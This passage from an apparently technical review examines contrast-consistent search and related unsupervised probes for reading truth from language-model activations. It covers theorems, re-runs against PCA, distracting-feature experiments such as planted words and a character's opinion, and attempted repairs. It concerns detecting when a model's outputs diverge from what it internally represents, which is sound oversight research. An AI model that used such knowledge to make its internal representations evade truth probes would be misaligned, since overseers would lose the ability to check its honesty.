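Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that a zero-loss probe exists for every property, not that such a probe can be linear or that training would find it. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model. In their discussion post, they argued that the burden of proof was on the other side, since nobody had given a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to find knowledge rather than many other things.

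On small datasets, linear probes can express nearly all of these solutions for the questions they train on. A probe for GPT-J has 4,096 weights, so with fewer than about 2,000 pairs of texts, it has more weights than there are texts. Normalisation makes the scores for each label average zero, which prevents the probe from giving every question the same answer. If the activations are otherwise linearly independent, some choice of weights will fit almost any other set of answers.

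Fitting the training questions this way is little evidence that a probe will fit new ones. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that the loss on unseen statements was sometimes above 0.2, worse than a constant guess, and attributes this to severe overfitting. A linear probe can answer new questions consistently only if it uses a property that the model represents along some direction. This requirement excludes most of the 2ⁿ properties in the first theorem, but it may not exclude the presence of a distracting word or another person's opinion.

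### Why PCA may also depend on consistency

Emmons had argued that the consistency loss can't contribute much to CCS, because PCA nearly matches it. Farquhar and colleagues agree, and write that PCA ignores consistency entirely. But a calculation that Emmons credits to Nora Belrose shows that PCA does take some account of consistency.

For a given direction, let X be the score of the text with the first label and Y the score of the text with the second. Contrast-pair PCA looks for the direction along which X − Y varies most. With E standing for the average over all the pairs,

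Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] − (E[X] − E[Y])²

Normalisation makes E[X] and E[Y] zero. Expanding the square then gives

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. For example, if every score is 2 or −2, the variance is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 when the two scores in each pair are always opposite, 8 when they are unrelated, and 0 when they are always equal.

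PCA also rewards consistency, so its success doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant, which helps the defenders of CCS in one respect. Emmons's comparison shows only that CCS's particular loss function adds little to what PCA already does.

But the decomposition also supports the critics. The quantity that combines confidence and consistency is the variance of the pair differences, which determines how salient a feature is in this setting. Laurito and colleagues use the same decomposition to explain why CCS favours salient features. In the three-number example, the exclusive-or of label and last word is perfectly consistent, with a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Truth would have a higher variance only if the model represented it more strongly.

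The two methods can still pick different directions. Suppose that along one direction X is 6 or −6 while Y is always 0. The variance is 36, so PCA would choose this direction over the perfectly consistent one, which has a variance of 16. A CCS probe using this direction would give every text with the second label the same probability, so its loss could never get close to zero. The similar accuracy of the two methods suggests that such directions rarely have the highest variance in real data.

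### How many truth-like features there could be

Burns's plan assumed that a model would represent only a few truth-like features. In a comment under Burns's 2022 post, Roger described a case in which there would be an astronomical number. In his example, a model has d activations and represents d facts, the first as (1, 0, 0, …), the second as (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. It represents the negation of each fact as the same list with the sign reversed. Any direction made up entirely of 1s and −1s then gives every statement a score of 1 or −1 and its negation the opposite score, so with a large enough weight its loss is practically zero. There are 2ᵈ such directions, one for each way of labelling the facts true or false, so three facts give eight directions.

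In this model, a linear probe can express every solution in the first theorem. Roger thought real models were unlikely to store facts this way. He expected them to store *groups* of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. He thought combinations of these groups could still produce on the order of 2 to the power of several hundred truth-like features.

Another commenter objected that a model can't hold exponentially many features, because it has too few parameters to specify them. The number of parameters grows as d² times the network's depth, and the best depth grows roughly as log d, so the number of features can grow no faster than d² log d. For GPT-J, d² is about 17 million, far less than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

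Both arguments can be right, because Roger and the other commenter were counting different things. Roger used "feature" for any direction in activation space, and "truth-like" for any direction with a low CCS loss. The other commenter used "feature" to mean something closer to an independent piece of information that the model stores. The model with three facts has eight truth-like directions but stores only three pieces of information.

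Burns's claim about what a model represents fits the second meaning better. But a search like CCS can only test directions, so the first meaning determines what it can return. Roger agreed that restricting the search to features the model uses might help, but said he didn't know what the restriction should be.

Burns had suggested making each new feature uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This limits the list to at most d features, but the right direction might be a mixture of several of them. Roger had this possibility in mind when he wrote in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that identifying a model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits. Choosing one of 20 orthogonal probes takes fewer than five bits, but choosing which of the 20 to include in a mixture takes 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million possibilities.

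The bits matter only if the mixtures classify statements differently. In a second example from Roger, every true statement is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each of the d activations then separates true from false perfectly, so there are d orthogonal probes that classify every statement identically. Alex Mennen described a noisier version of the same situation in the comments. Finding 20 accurate orthogonal probes is therefore compatible with both Burns's view that there is functionally one feature and Roger's view that there are many.

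CCS and labelled probes fell to chance once Roger had removed the mean-difference direction, which Burns saw as support for a single feature. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing that direction gives the true and false groups the same average, and a commenter showed with artificial data that this alone can make a linear classifier fail. Roger agreed that the effect was not specific to neural networks, though he noted that it can fail to occur when a few extreme points distort the averages. Chance accuracy also shows only that the probes no longer found *truth*, since a CCS probe that had found a different truth-like feature, such as the last word, would score at chance too.

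### Whether stricter logic would be enough

Another commenter on Burns's post proposed testing other logical relations besides negation. For example, if a feature marks both P and "if P then Q" as true, it should also mark Q as true. This test would catch the probe that tracks "Banana" and "Shed", because the random word after a compound statement is unrelated to the words after its parts.

But logic only requires the answers to be consistent. If n simple statements don't logically constrain one another, there are 2ⁿ ways to label them true or false, and each labelling determines the truth value of every "and", "or" and "if" statement built from them. All of these labellings are consistent, including those that get most of the simple statements wrong, so a coherent but mistaken set of beliefs would pass every test of logical consistency. In a talk about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues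 suggested going beyond consistency, for instance by studying a model's inner workings to see whether it represents truth in a structurally different way from other features.

Logical consistency alone therefore can't single out truth, however many rules the loss includes. A defence of CCS has to rest on a claim about how language models represent truth, such as that it is more salient than other consistent features, simpler to extract, or one of only a few features that a search will find. Burns's hypotheses and Christiano's question about simplicity concern such properties, and the theorems don't settle them.

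## Re-runs of the method against simpler ones

The theorems don't establish how salient truth is in real language models. Several researchers have studied this by comparing contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ordinary questions with simpler methods that use the same activations. If a simpler method gets as many answers right, the CCS loss can't be contributing much to its accuracy.

### The comparison in the original paper

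Burns and colleagues made the first such comparison themselves, using two methods that start from the same normalised contrast pairs as CCS. For each pair, both methods subtract the activations of one text from those of the other. Contrast-pair PCA then takes the direction along which these differences vary most. Bimodal salience search looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, one on each side of zero. It rates a direction by the ratio

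(variance of the scores below zero + variance of the scores above zero) / variance of all the scores

and an optimiser searches for the direction with the lowest ratio. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so this method, unlike PCA, doesn't favour a direction just because the numbers along it are large.

The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten datasets and all the prompts.

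| Model | CCS | Bimodal salience search | Contrast-pair PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
| Average of these five | 71.2 | 69.8 | 69.2 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 58.9 |

Emmons pointed out that the simpler methods reach 98% and 97% of CCS's average accuracy, and concluded that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of CCS's accuracy. Dividing the raw accuracies understates the gap, since guessing already gives 50%, but the simpler methods still achieve 93% and 91% of CCS's improvement over guessing. An appendix table in the paper, apparently for the same experiment, lists their accuracies as 70.2% and 70.1%, about a percentage point below CCS's.

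The averages leave out T0, on which contrast-pair PCA is 19 points behind CCS. T0 was trained on most of the datasets, which inflates its zero-shot accuracy, but that matters less when comparing two methods that use the same activations. With T0 included, PCA is 4.8 points behind CCS on average, or 2.9 according to the appendix table, while bimodal salience search stays within 1.3 points of CCS. The T0 results therefore show a weakness of PCA, but they don't show that the CCS loss is necessary.

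Two other results in the paper support Emmons's reading. When Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before the questions, the average accuracy of all three methods changed by at most 0.1 points, so CCS's resistance to those prompts doesn't come from its loss. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, though its accuracy varied a lot between datasets. One pair puts almost no constraint on a probe with thousands of weights, so the difference between the two texts probably supplied most of the information.

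Emmons suspected that the remaining gap might come from the offset b, which CCS learns and the other methods lack. But b has no direct effect on the answers. CCS answers "yes" when (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)/2 is above 0.5, which is the same as p⁺ being greater than p⁻. Since the sigmoid always increases, this happens exactly when

θ · x⁺ + b > θ · x⁻ + b

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised activations of the two texts. The offset cancels, leaving θ · (x⁺ − x⁻) > 0. CCS therefore classifies by the differences within pairs, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) found in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. The simpler methods do the same, so the three differ only in how they choose θ. At most, the offset can influence which θ the optimiser reaches.

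In the re-run by Fry and colleagues, contrast-pair PCA averaged 73.1% and CCS 71.1%, though each method did better on some datasets. The two methods produced quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was about 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees.

Fry and colleagues also designed a loss that makes the geometry of CCS easier to see. It depends on the angles that θ makes with the midpoint of each pair and with the displacement from one text to the other. A good probe's output should depend on how the two texts differ and not on what they share, which the midpoint captures. When these two aims are weighted in a particular way, the new loss yields a probe very similar to the CCS probe. CCS thus balances the two angles, whereas PCA uses only the displacements.

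### How well random probes do

Roger and Fry et al. also tested untrained probes with random weights. Roger's averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, and Fry et al.'s averaged 63.9%. In Fry et al.'s experiment, CCS scored 7 points higher than the random probes and PCA scored 9 points higher. Measured against 50%, the gains would have been 21 and 23 points.

A simple model shows how a random probe can do so well. Suppose the correct answer shifts every pair difference by the same amount, in one direction for "yes" and in the opposite direction for "no". Everything else adds random variation, spread evenly over many directions. Let r² be the variance due to the correct answer divided by the total variance due to everything else. A random direction picks up some of both, and under the better of the two labellings its average accuracy is

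1/2 + arctan(r)/π

If truth accounts for half of the variance in the pair differences, r is 1 and the accuracy is 75%, the figure Roger reported. An accuracy of 63.9% corresponds to truth accounting for about 18% of the variance. These percentages are only illustrative, because real activations are less regular than this calculation assumes, but they suggest that truth was very salient within the pairs on Roger's easy datasets.

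Burns similarly read the result as a bit more evidence that accurate directions can be quite salient. The result also supports Emmons, because a random probe benefits from the contrast pairs and the normalisation without using the loss.

One of Roger's experiments favoured CCS: a single CCS probe trained on all of a model's datasets together did about as well as separate probes trained on each. CCS was therefore not picking up unrelated shortcuts in different datasets, though Roger cautioned that the shared property might still not be what the model believes. The experiment covered only UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Roger ran a modified version of the original code and warned that both public releases of that code contained major bugs.

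### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. On UnifiedQA, with probes trained on all the datasets together, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. Burns's explanation was that many different planes can separate two groups of points that lie far apart. CCS classifies each question by the difference between the two members of its pair, so the two groups here are the differences for "yes" questions and the differences for "no" questions, and the planes all pass through the origin.

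To see how this could produce Roger's results, suppose that each pair difference is a list of 20 numbers. Each number is 1 plus random noise if the answer is "yes", and −1 plus random noise if it is "no". The noise is independent for each number and has a standard deviation of 0.7. A probe that uses any one of these numbers alone gets 92% of the questions right, because the noise reverses the number's sign 8% of the time. There are therefore 20 accurate probes at right angles to one another, although there is only one feature.

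Suppose instead that only the first ten numbers follow the truth, and the other ten follow common opinion, which is right on 95% of the questions. The table compares the two cases.

| | One feature, 20 copies | Two features, 10 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe reading one of the first ten numbers | 92% | 92% |
| Accuracy of a probe reading one of the other ten | 92% | 88% |
| Best accuracy left after removing the mean-difference direction | 50% | 60% |
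| Accuracy of a probe reading one of the other ten, on questions where opinion is wrong | 92% | 8% |

On ordinary questions, both cases roughly match what Roger found: many probes are accurate, but they do little better than chance once the mean difference is removed. His figure of about 50% after removal fits the first case slightly better, but the second case would also be close to 50% if there were more noise or if common opinion were right more often. Only the last row clearly separates the two cases, and it requires questions that common opinion gets wrong.

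An easier test would be to count how often the probes agree, which Roger didn't report. The first two are 92% and 91% accurate, so they must agree on between 83% and 99% of the questions. Agreement near 99% would mean they are functionally equivalent on these datasets, as Burns supposed, while agreement near 84% would mean their mistakes are unrelated.

A commenter proposed combining the 20 probes, which would help show whether they make the same mistakes. In the one-feature example, averaging all 20 numbers reduces the noise to 0.16, so the combined probe is almost never wrong. Combining the real probes won't help if they all fail on the same questions, perhaps because the answers aren't encoded in the model. Roger expected little improvement because a combination of linear probes is itself a linear probe, which training could have found directly. Nobody in the discussion reported combining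 the probes.

### What removing the mean difference can show

The drop to chance is weak support for Burns's idea of a single truth-like feature, because giving the true and false statements the same average activation can by itself make a linear classifier fail. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a theorem from research on erasing concepts shows that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness. *LEACE* (2023) defines linear guardedness to mean, roughly, that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss.

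The proof that equal averages are enough is short. For a convex loss, a probe's average loss on the true statements is at least as high as its loss at their average activation, and the same holds for the false statements. If the two averages are equal, giving every statement the probe's output at that shared average therefore results in a loss no higher than the probe's own.

Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, so the labelled probe's drop to chance was almost guaranteed, however many truth-like features the model had. The theorem constrains accuracy less, because accuracy isn't a convex loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still be informative when measured by AUROC. The theorem also doesn't cover the CCS loss, which isn't convex either, so the failure of CCS is more informative than the labelled probe's. However, the two-feature example shows that a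 second feature could be present and still leave little for CCS to find.

Roger's other finding is harder to answer. Removing the direction CCS found lowered the next probe's accuracy only from 92% to 91%, so that direction classifies well but doesn't capture most of the linearly available information about truth. Burns had suggested that the difference between the averages of the two groups CCS finds might be a better direction. No published study appears to have tested this, although the test would need only Roger's set-up and a few extra lines of code.

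### Reading the activations after the answer

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues read the activations at the end of the answer. Roger tested the effect of adding text after it. On UnifiedQA, the extra text made no difference. On GPT-J, an added full stop had no effect either, but a confirmation such as "That's right!" made CCS much less accurate at the last layer, without affecting logistic regression. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggested that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly what helps to predict the next token, which may have little to do with whether the preceding statement was true.

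GPT-J is an autoregressive model, and Burns had already found CCS less consistent on such models. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang investigated why and improved the method's accuracy on them, following earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. They also used the logic of "and" to decide which group of statements is true, as the appendix of the CCS paper had suggested.

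The choice of token matters even more for PCA. Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, and ran CCS from 30 random starting points. They read the activations once at the answer and once at the full stop after it. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the median of the 30 runs for CCS. The last column shows their own method, which uses a formula instead of an optimiser.

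| Dataset | CCS, answer | PCA, answer | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | Formula, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 | 82 | 93 | 86 | 89 |
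| SNLI | 86 | 77 | 85 | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 55 | 54 | 47 | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 50 | 49 | 57 | 58 | 58 |
| Average | 84 | 82 | 84 | 69 | 84 |

With activations taken at the answer, contrast-pair PCA is about two points behind CCS on average, the same gap Emmons found in the original paper. With activations taken at the full stop, it is 15 points behind, almost entirely because it drops to 51–56% on three datasets where CCS scores 92–98%.

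The activations still represent truth in those three cases. The second principal component gets 97% on the city statements and 92% on the Amazon reviews, and the fourth gets 94% on the comparisons. PCA fails because it relies on the first component, and something else varies more than truth does. Burns had run into a milder version of this problem before developing CCS.

### Consistency relative to variance

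Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should look for directions that are consistent *relative to* how much the activations vary along them. Let X and Y again be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Contrast-pair PCA maximises the variance of X − Y, which can be large simply because both scores vary a lot. The formula in the table subtracts the variance of the individual scores:

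Var(X − Y) − E[X²] − E[Y²] = −2E[XY]

Only the part that rewards opposite scores remains. A second version of the method divides Var(X − Y) by E[X²] + E[Y²] instead. This ratio is 2 when the two scores are always exact opposites, 1 when they are unrelated and 0 when they are always equal.

For example, suppose that along the truth direction X is 2 or −2 and Y is always the opposite, so the variance of X − Y is 16. Along another direction, X and Y are unrelated and each has a variance of 10, so the variance of X − Y is 20. PCA therefore returns the irrelevant direction. The subtracted version gives 8 for the truth direction and 0 for the other, and the ratio gives 2 and 1, so both favor the truth direction.

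Both versions are eigenproblems, a standard calculation in linear algebra that returns a complete set of directions ranked by how well they do. Neither uses the random starting point that makes CCS results vary between runs. At the full stop on EntailmentBank, for instance, individual CCS runs scored from 48% to 94%, while the two formulas scored 89% and 90%. Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which might avoid some of the bad runs. Where CCS was stable, the formulas matched it almost exactly.

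In Schouten and Bloem's loss-term experiment, the confidence term mattered more for accuracy than the consistency term. On the IMDB reviews, probes trained on the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations. But the experiment's scores for full CCS match those at the answer token, where PCA works well anyway, so it doesn't show that CCS could do without its consistency term at the full stop.

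Some evidence also counts against rewarding consistency. The research group EleutherAI tried to improve on contrast-pair PCA with an adjustable formula, but called the project largely unsuccessful. On models trained to make systematic errors, rewarding variance improved results when averaged over all layers, while rewarding negation consistency made them slightly worse.

The claim that CCS reduces to PCA thus holds fairly well for accuracy at the answer token, where the original paper made the comparison, but not at the full stop. Given good contrast pairs, though, a standard calculation can match CCS at both tokens without its loss function or optimiser. Emmons was right that the particular loss adds little, but Burns and colleagues were right that consistency is useful for finding truth, since the formulas differ from contrast-pair PCA only in giving more weight to consistency and less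 to variance.

### Datasets with more than one consistent feature

None of the methods did well on COPA or RTE. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also reports low accuracy for CCS, between 53% and 67% on three newer benchmarks, even using the most accurate layer. Low scores like these could mean that the model doesn't represent which answers are correct, or that the search found the wrong feature.

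Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalues help to tell these apart. Each direction's eigenvalue measures how strongly the two texts in a pair take opposite scores along it. If the pairs differ in only one respect, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for the Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were more spread out for SNLI, and in general they were most spread out on the datasets where CCS was least reliable.

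Two eigenvalues stood out on COPA, a dataset in which the task is to pick the more likely cause or effect of an event from two options. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the most extreme scores along the top direction and found that it tracked whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant. After a sentence about a host serving dinner, for instance, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. When one option is bad and the other good, a probe for sentiment can give the two texts opposite answers just as consistently as a probe for truth. This distraction occurs naturally in COPA, an ordinary dataset that Burns and colleagues had used themselves.

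The second direction on COPA predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of the 30 CCS runs. So the model represented some of the answers, but CCS usually missed them because another consistent feature was more prominent.

The COPA result counts against Burns's suggestion that there is functionally one truth-like feature, at least as a general rule, because the two most consistent directions give different answers to the same questions and only one of them has much to do with truth. Burns made the suggestion about UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets that those models handle well, so it may still hold there. Schouten and Bloem didn't report the CCS loss of either direction, although they think the loss rewards high relative consistency.

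Burns's earlier idea of listing the candidates works better. The search ranked truth second on COPA, so a list of two would have included it. In another experiment, Schouten and Bloem used statements about cities in four versions, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. The first three directions corresponded to the truth of the statement, the truth of the statement without its negation, and the presence of the negation. These are short lists of features that people can recognise, closer to the handful Burns expected than to the enormous number in Roger's mathematical example. But Schouten and Bloem needed labels to see that the second direction on COPA tracked truth, and the ranking by consistency put sentiment first.

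## Experiments with distracting features, and attempted repairs

On COPA, sentiment happened to be more prominent than truth, and contrast-consistent search (CCS) usually found sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues had deliberately created similar distractions in 2023, adding text that had no bearing on the right answer and checking whether the probes followed the answer or the added text. Other researchers have since tried to make unsupervised methods resist such distractions. A repair is most convincing when it handles a distraction its designers didn't anticipate.

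### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues used three datasets from the CCS paper: IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (texts to be classified by topic). They tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version further trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, an autoregressive model with 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tried contrast-pair PCA and k-means, a standard algorithm that here sorted the pair differences into two clusters. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

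The first experiment used the random last words from the critics' theoretical example, "Banana" and "Shed". On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the unmodified film reviews accurately, but adding the random words reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means now separated "Banana" from "Shed". Many, but not all, of the CCS runs identified the last word with 100% accuracy, although the runs differed only in their starting weights. In those successful runs, training found the kind of probe that the critics' first theorem had shown could exist.

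The outcome depended on the model and the dataset. On DBpedia, the correct choice remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations, so PCA and k-means still did well. CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the random word. Keeping the run with the lowest loss would help here only if probes for the correct choice had a lower loss than probes for the random word. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, though some CCS runs still found the random word.

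Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained information about truth. Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its own training data, but Laurito and colleagues later repeated the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B and found that it classified 94% of unseen reviews correctly. The unsupervised methods therefore failed because they chose a different direction, not because the random words had erased the one for truth.

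### A character's stated opinion

Real datasets rarely contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is", completed with one of the two labels.

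On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. This time the CCS runs were mostly consistent. Farquhar and colleagues found similar results on the other datasets and in the other layers of Chinchilla they tried. One mention of Alice's view was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several in T5-FLAN-XXL, where the CCS runs also varied more.

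These results don't show that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a probe could get the same score by detecting whether the label repeats the word that follows "Alice thinks it is". If Alice says "positive", for example, only the text with the label "positive" repeats her word. Such a probe gives opposite answers to the two texts, as the CCS loss requires, and its answers always match Alice's opinion.

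Defenders can also point to the wording in reply. If everyone in the story copies Alice's answers, "I think it is positive" may be true whenever Alice thinks the review is positive. A probe for the truth of that sentence would follow Alice's opinion too. This reply doesn't work for the random words, which don't affect what the label means.

### An implied opinion

In the third experiment, Alice didn't give an opinion on the text to be classified, so there was no word to repeat. Farquhar and colleagues used DBpedia texts, half of them about companies, each with two possible topics. Each prompt began with three examples of Alice's answers. In the modified version, she answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt included an explanation that she always gets those wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Each prompt ended with a new text and either 'Alice says "Choice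 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. The effect didn't appear on the other two models. The T5-FLAN-XXL probes were accurate with either prompt, and the T5-11B probes seemed to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company.

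Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect on three smaller models and couldn't. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate even for texts about companies, and none came close to giving Alice's answer consistently. PCA got 100% of those texts right. Yet the prompt had a large effect on what the models themselves answered:

| Model | Correct answers on company texts, ordinary prompt | With Alice's dislike of companies |
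|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

Mistral-7B's output followed a character who gives wrong answers, but an unsupervised probe on its activations still found the right ones. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this kind of success. It is better evidence than their own test with absurd answers in the prompt, because that prompt hardly affected most of their models.

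But Laurito and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Chinchilla is about ten times larger and represents Alice's opinion more prominently. If so, the problem would get worse as models grow, and Burns's plan is meant for models far more capable than Chinchilla. This explanation is only a guess, because the comparison is between one large model and several small ones.

Farquhar and colleagues had also failed to find the effect when they tried implied political stances. So the evidence that CCS picks up other people's unstated beliefs comes from about half of the runs on a single model. Even in those runs, the sentence to complete was about what Alice *says*, so her wrong answer was the correct completion. The evidence that CCS follows planted words is much stronger.

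### Changes of instruction

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without inserting a distracting feature. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The second added instructions to read the question literally and avoid common myths. The third framed these as instructions given to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, did better with the second and third prompts than with the default. On the two T5 models, the differences were less systematic.

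The critics took this to show that the methods weren't detecting knowledge, since what a model knows shouldn't depend on whether it is told to take questions literally. It also meant that a user without labels would have no principled way to choose a prompt.

Laurito and colleagues ran their version of the experiment mainly on CommonClaim, another collection of true and false statements, because they thought TruthfulQA contained too many ambiguous questions and their results on it varied too much to support a conclusion. On Mistral-7B, logistic regression scored 81% with all three prompts, while PCA rose from 66% with the default prompt to 79% with either of the others. The instructions apparently made information about truth more prominent without adding to what a linear probe could use. The model's own answers didn't improve, scoring 72% with the default prompt and 71% and 65% with the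 others.

This supports the critics' claim that the methods depend on salience. It also fits Burns's suggestion that a simple change to the prompt could bring out a model's representation of truth, though that approach still needs a way to find the right prompt when nobody knows the answers.

In the last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods' answers and found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They left out k-means, which had performed much like PCA throughout. The baseline is easy to exceed, because two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions, and any two such methods that tend to get the same questions wrong will agree more often than that. The result is further evidence that CCS and PCA find similar features.

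### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues' repair targets these distractions by normalising each cluster of similar contrast pairs separately. The clustering algorithm determines the number of clusters, so the user needn't know what the distraction is or how many forms it takes. The researchers clustered only the training data and normalised the test data as a whole, because they wanted a probe that works on activations from outside the original clusters.

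The table shows accuracy in per cent on Mistral-7B, averaged over 50 probes. "Ordinary" is the normalisation from the CCS paper.

| Test | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clustered | PCA, ordinary | PCA, clustered | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Default prompt, CommonClaim | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
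| Literal instructions | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Professor Smith | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation recovered more than half of the performance lost to the random words. When the distraction was Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but did almost nothing for PCA. It had no effect on differences between prompts. Laurito and colleagues had expected this, because in that case there is no distraction to remove. They say the method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from simulated knowledge.

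The distractions harmed the probes less here than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes did no better than chance on the reviews when Alice's opinion was included, but few of them predicted her opinion. Averaged over six models, cluster normalisation helped in both experiments, and it helped more in the one with random words. But cluster normalisation made Phi-2's probes worse in the test with Alice.

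Cluster normalisation had worked on mostly new models, but only against the distractions it was built to remove. Canavan and colleagues later tried it on a new distraction, maths problems in which a professor endorses one of two solutions, chosen at random. It brought no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA. The clusters may not have followed the professor's answer, because maths problems differ in many other ways.

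### Paraphrases and opposites

EleutherAI's adjustable formula, which it calls VINC-S, adds a constraint from meaning. Someone who thinks a statement is true should think the same of its paraphrases. The formula therefore looks for a direction on which different wordings of one statement get similar scores. For any direction, it adds up

α · confidence − β · variation among paraphrases + γ · negation consistency + σ · separation of labelled examples

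and returns the direction with the highest total. The user chooses the four weights. Setting σ to zero makes the search unsupervised, apart from deciding which end of the direction means "true".

For example, suppose three wordings of a statement score 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 along one direction and 4, 2 and 0 along another. Both sets average 2, but the second direction gets a large penalty because its scores depend heavily on the wording. The penalty would count against a direction that tracked style or sentence length, but not against one that tracked "Banana" and "Shed" if every paraphrase ended in the same word. It also wouldn't count against a direction that tracked what people believe rather than what is true, because people who believe a falsehood still believe it when it is paraphrased.

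EleutherAI tested the formula on models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. It trained the probes on easy questions in contexts where the models answered truthfully, then tested them on harder questions where the models made errors. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.63 for the mean-difference direction and 0.611 for a version of contrast-pair PCA. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful".

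The work dates from spring 2023, before Farquhar and colleagues published, so it wasn't a response to their experiments. EleutherAI predicted that the extra constraint would help probes generalise to new cases, but the results gave this little support. EleutherAI suggests that the constraint may work better with more capable models.

Polarity-aware CCS is a check on an existing probe rather than another repair. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) wrote in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* that their goal was not to improve the probe's performance. They trained ordinary CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as a stereotype and its denial. They followed each statement with "Yes" and then with "No", which gave four probabilities per pair.

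One of their two measures, the contradiction index, is

p(safe, "Yes") · p(harmful, "Yes") + p(safe, "No") · p(harmful, "No")

A probe that accepts the safe statement and rejects the harmful one might give 0.92 · 0.11 + 0.08 · 0.89 = 0.17. A probe that accepts both might give 0.74 · 0.84 + 0.26 · 0.46 = 0.74. The other measure compares how strongly the probe accepts one statement with how strongly it rejects the opposite statement.

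Sadiekh and colleagues applied these measures to 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which changed the contradiction index by an average of 0.32 on the larger models. Using a rephrased opposite instead of negation made a difference of only 0.07. This suggests that the measures respond to what "not" means, and not only to an extra word.

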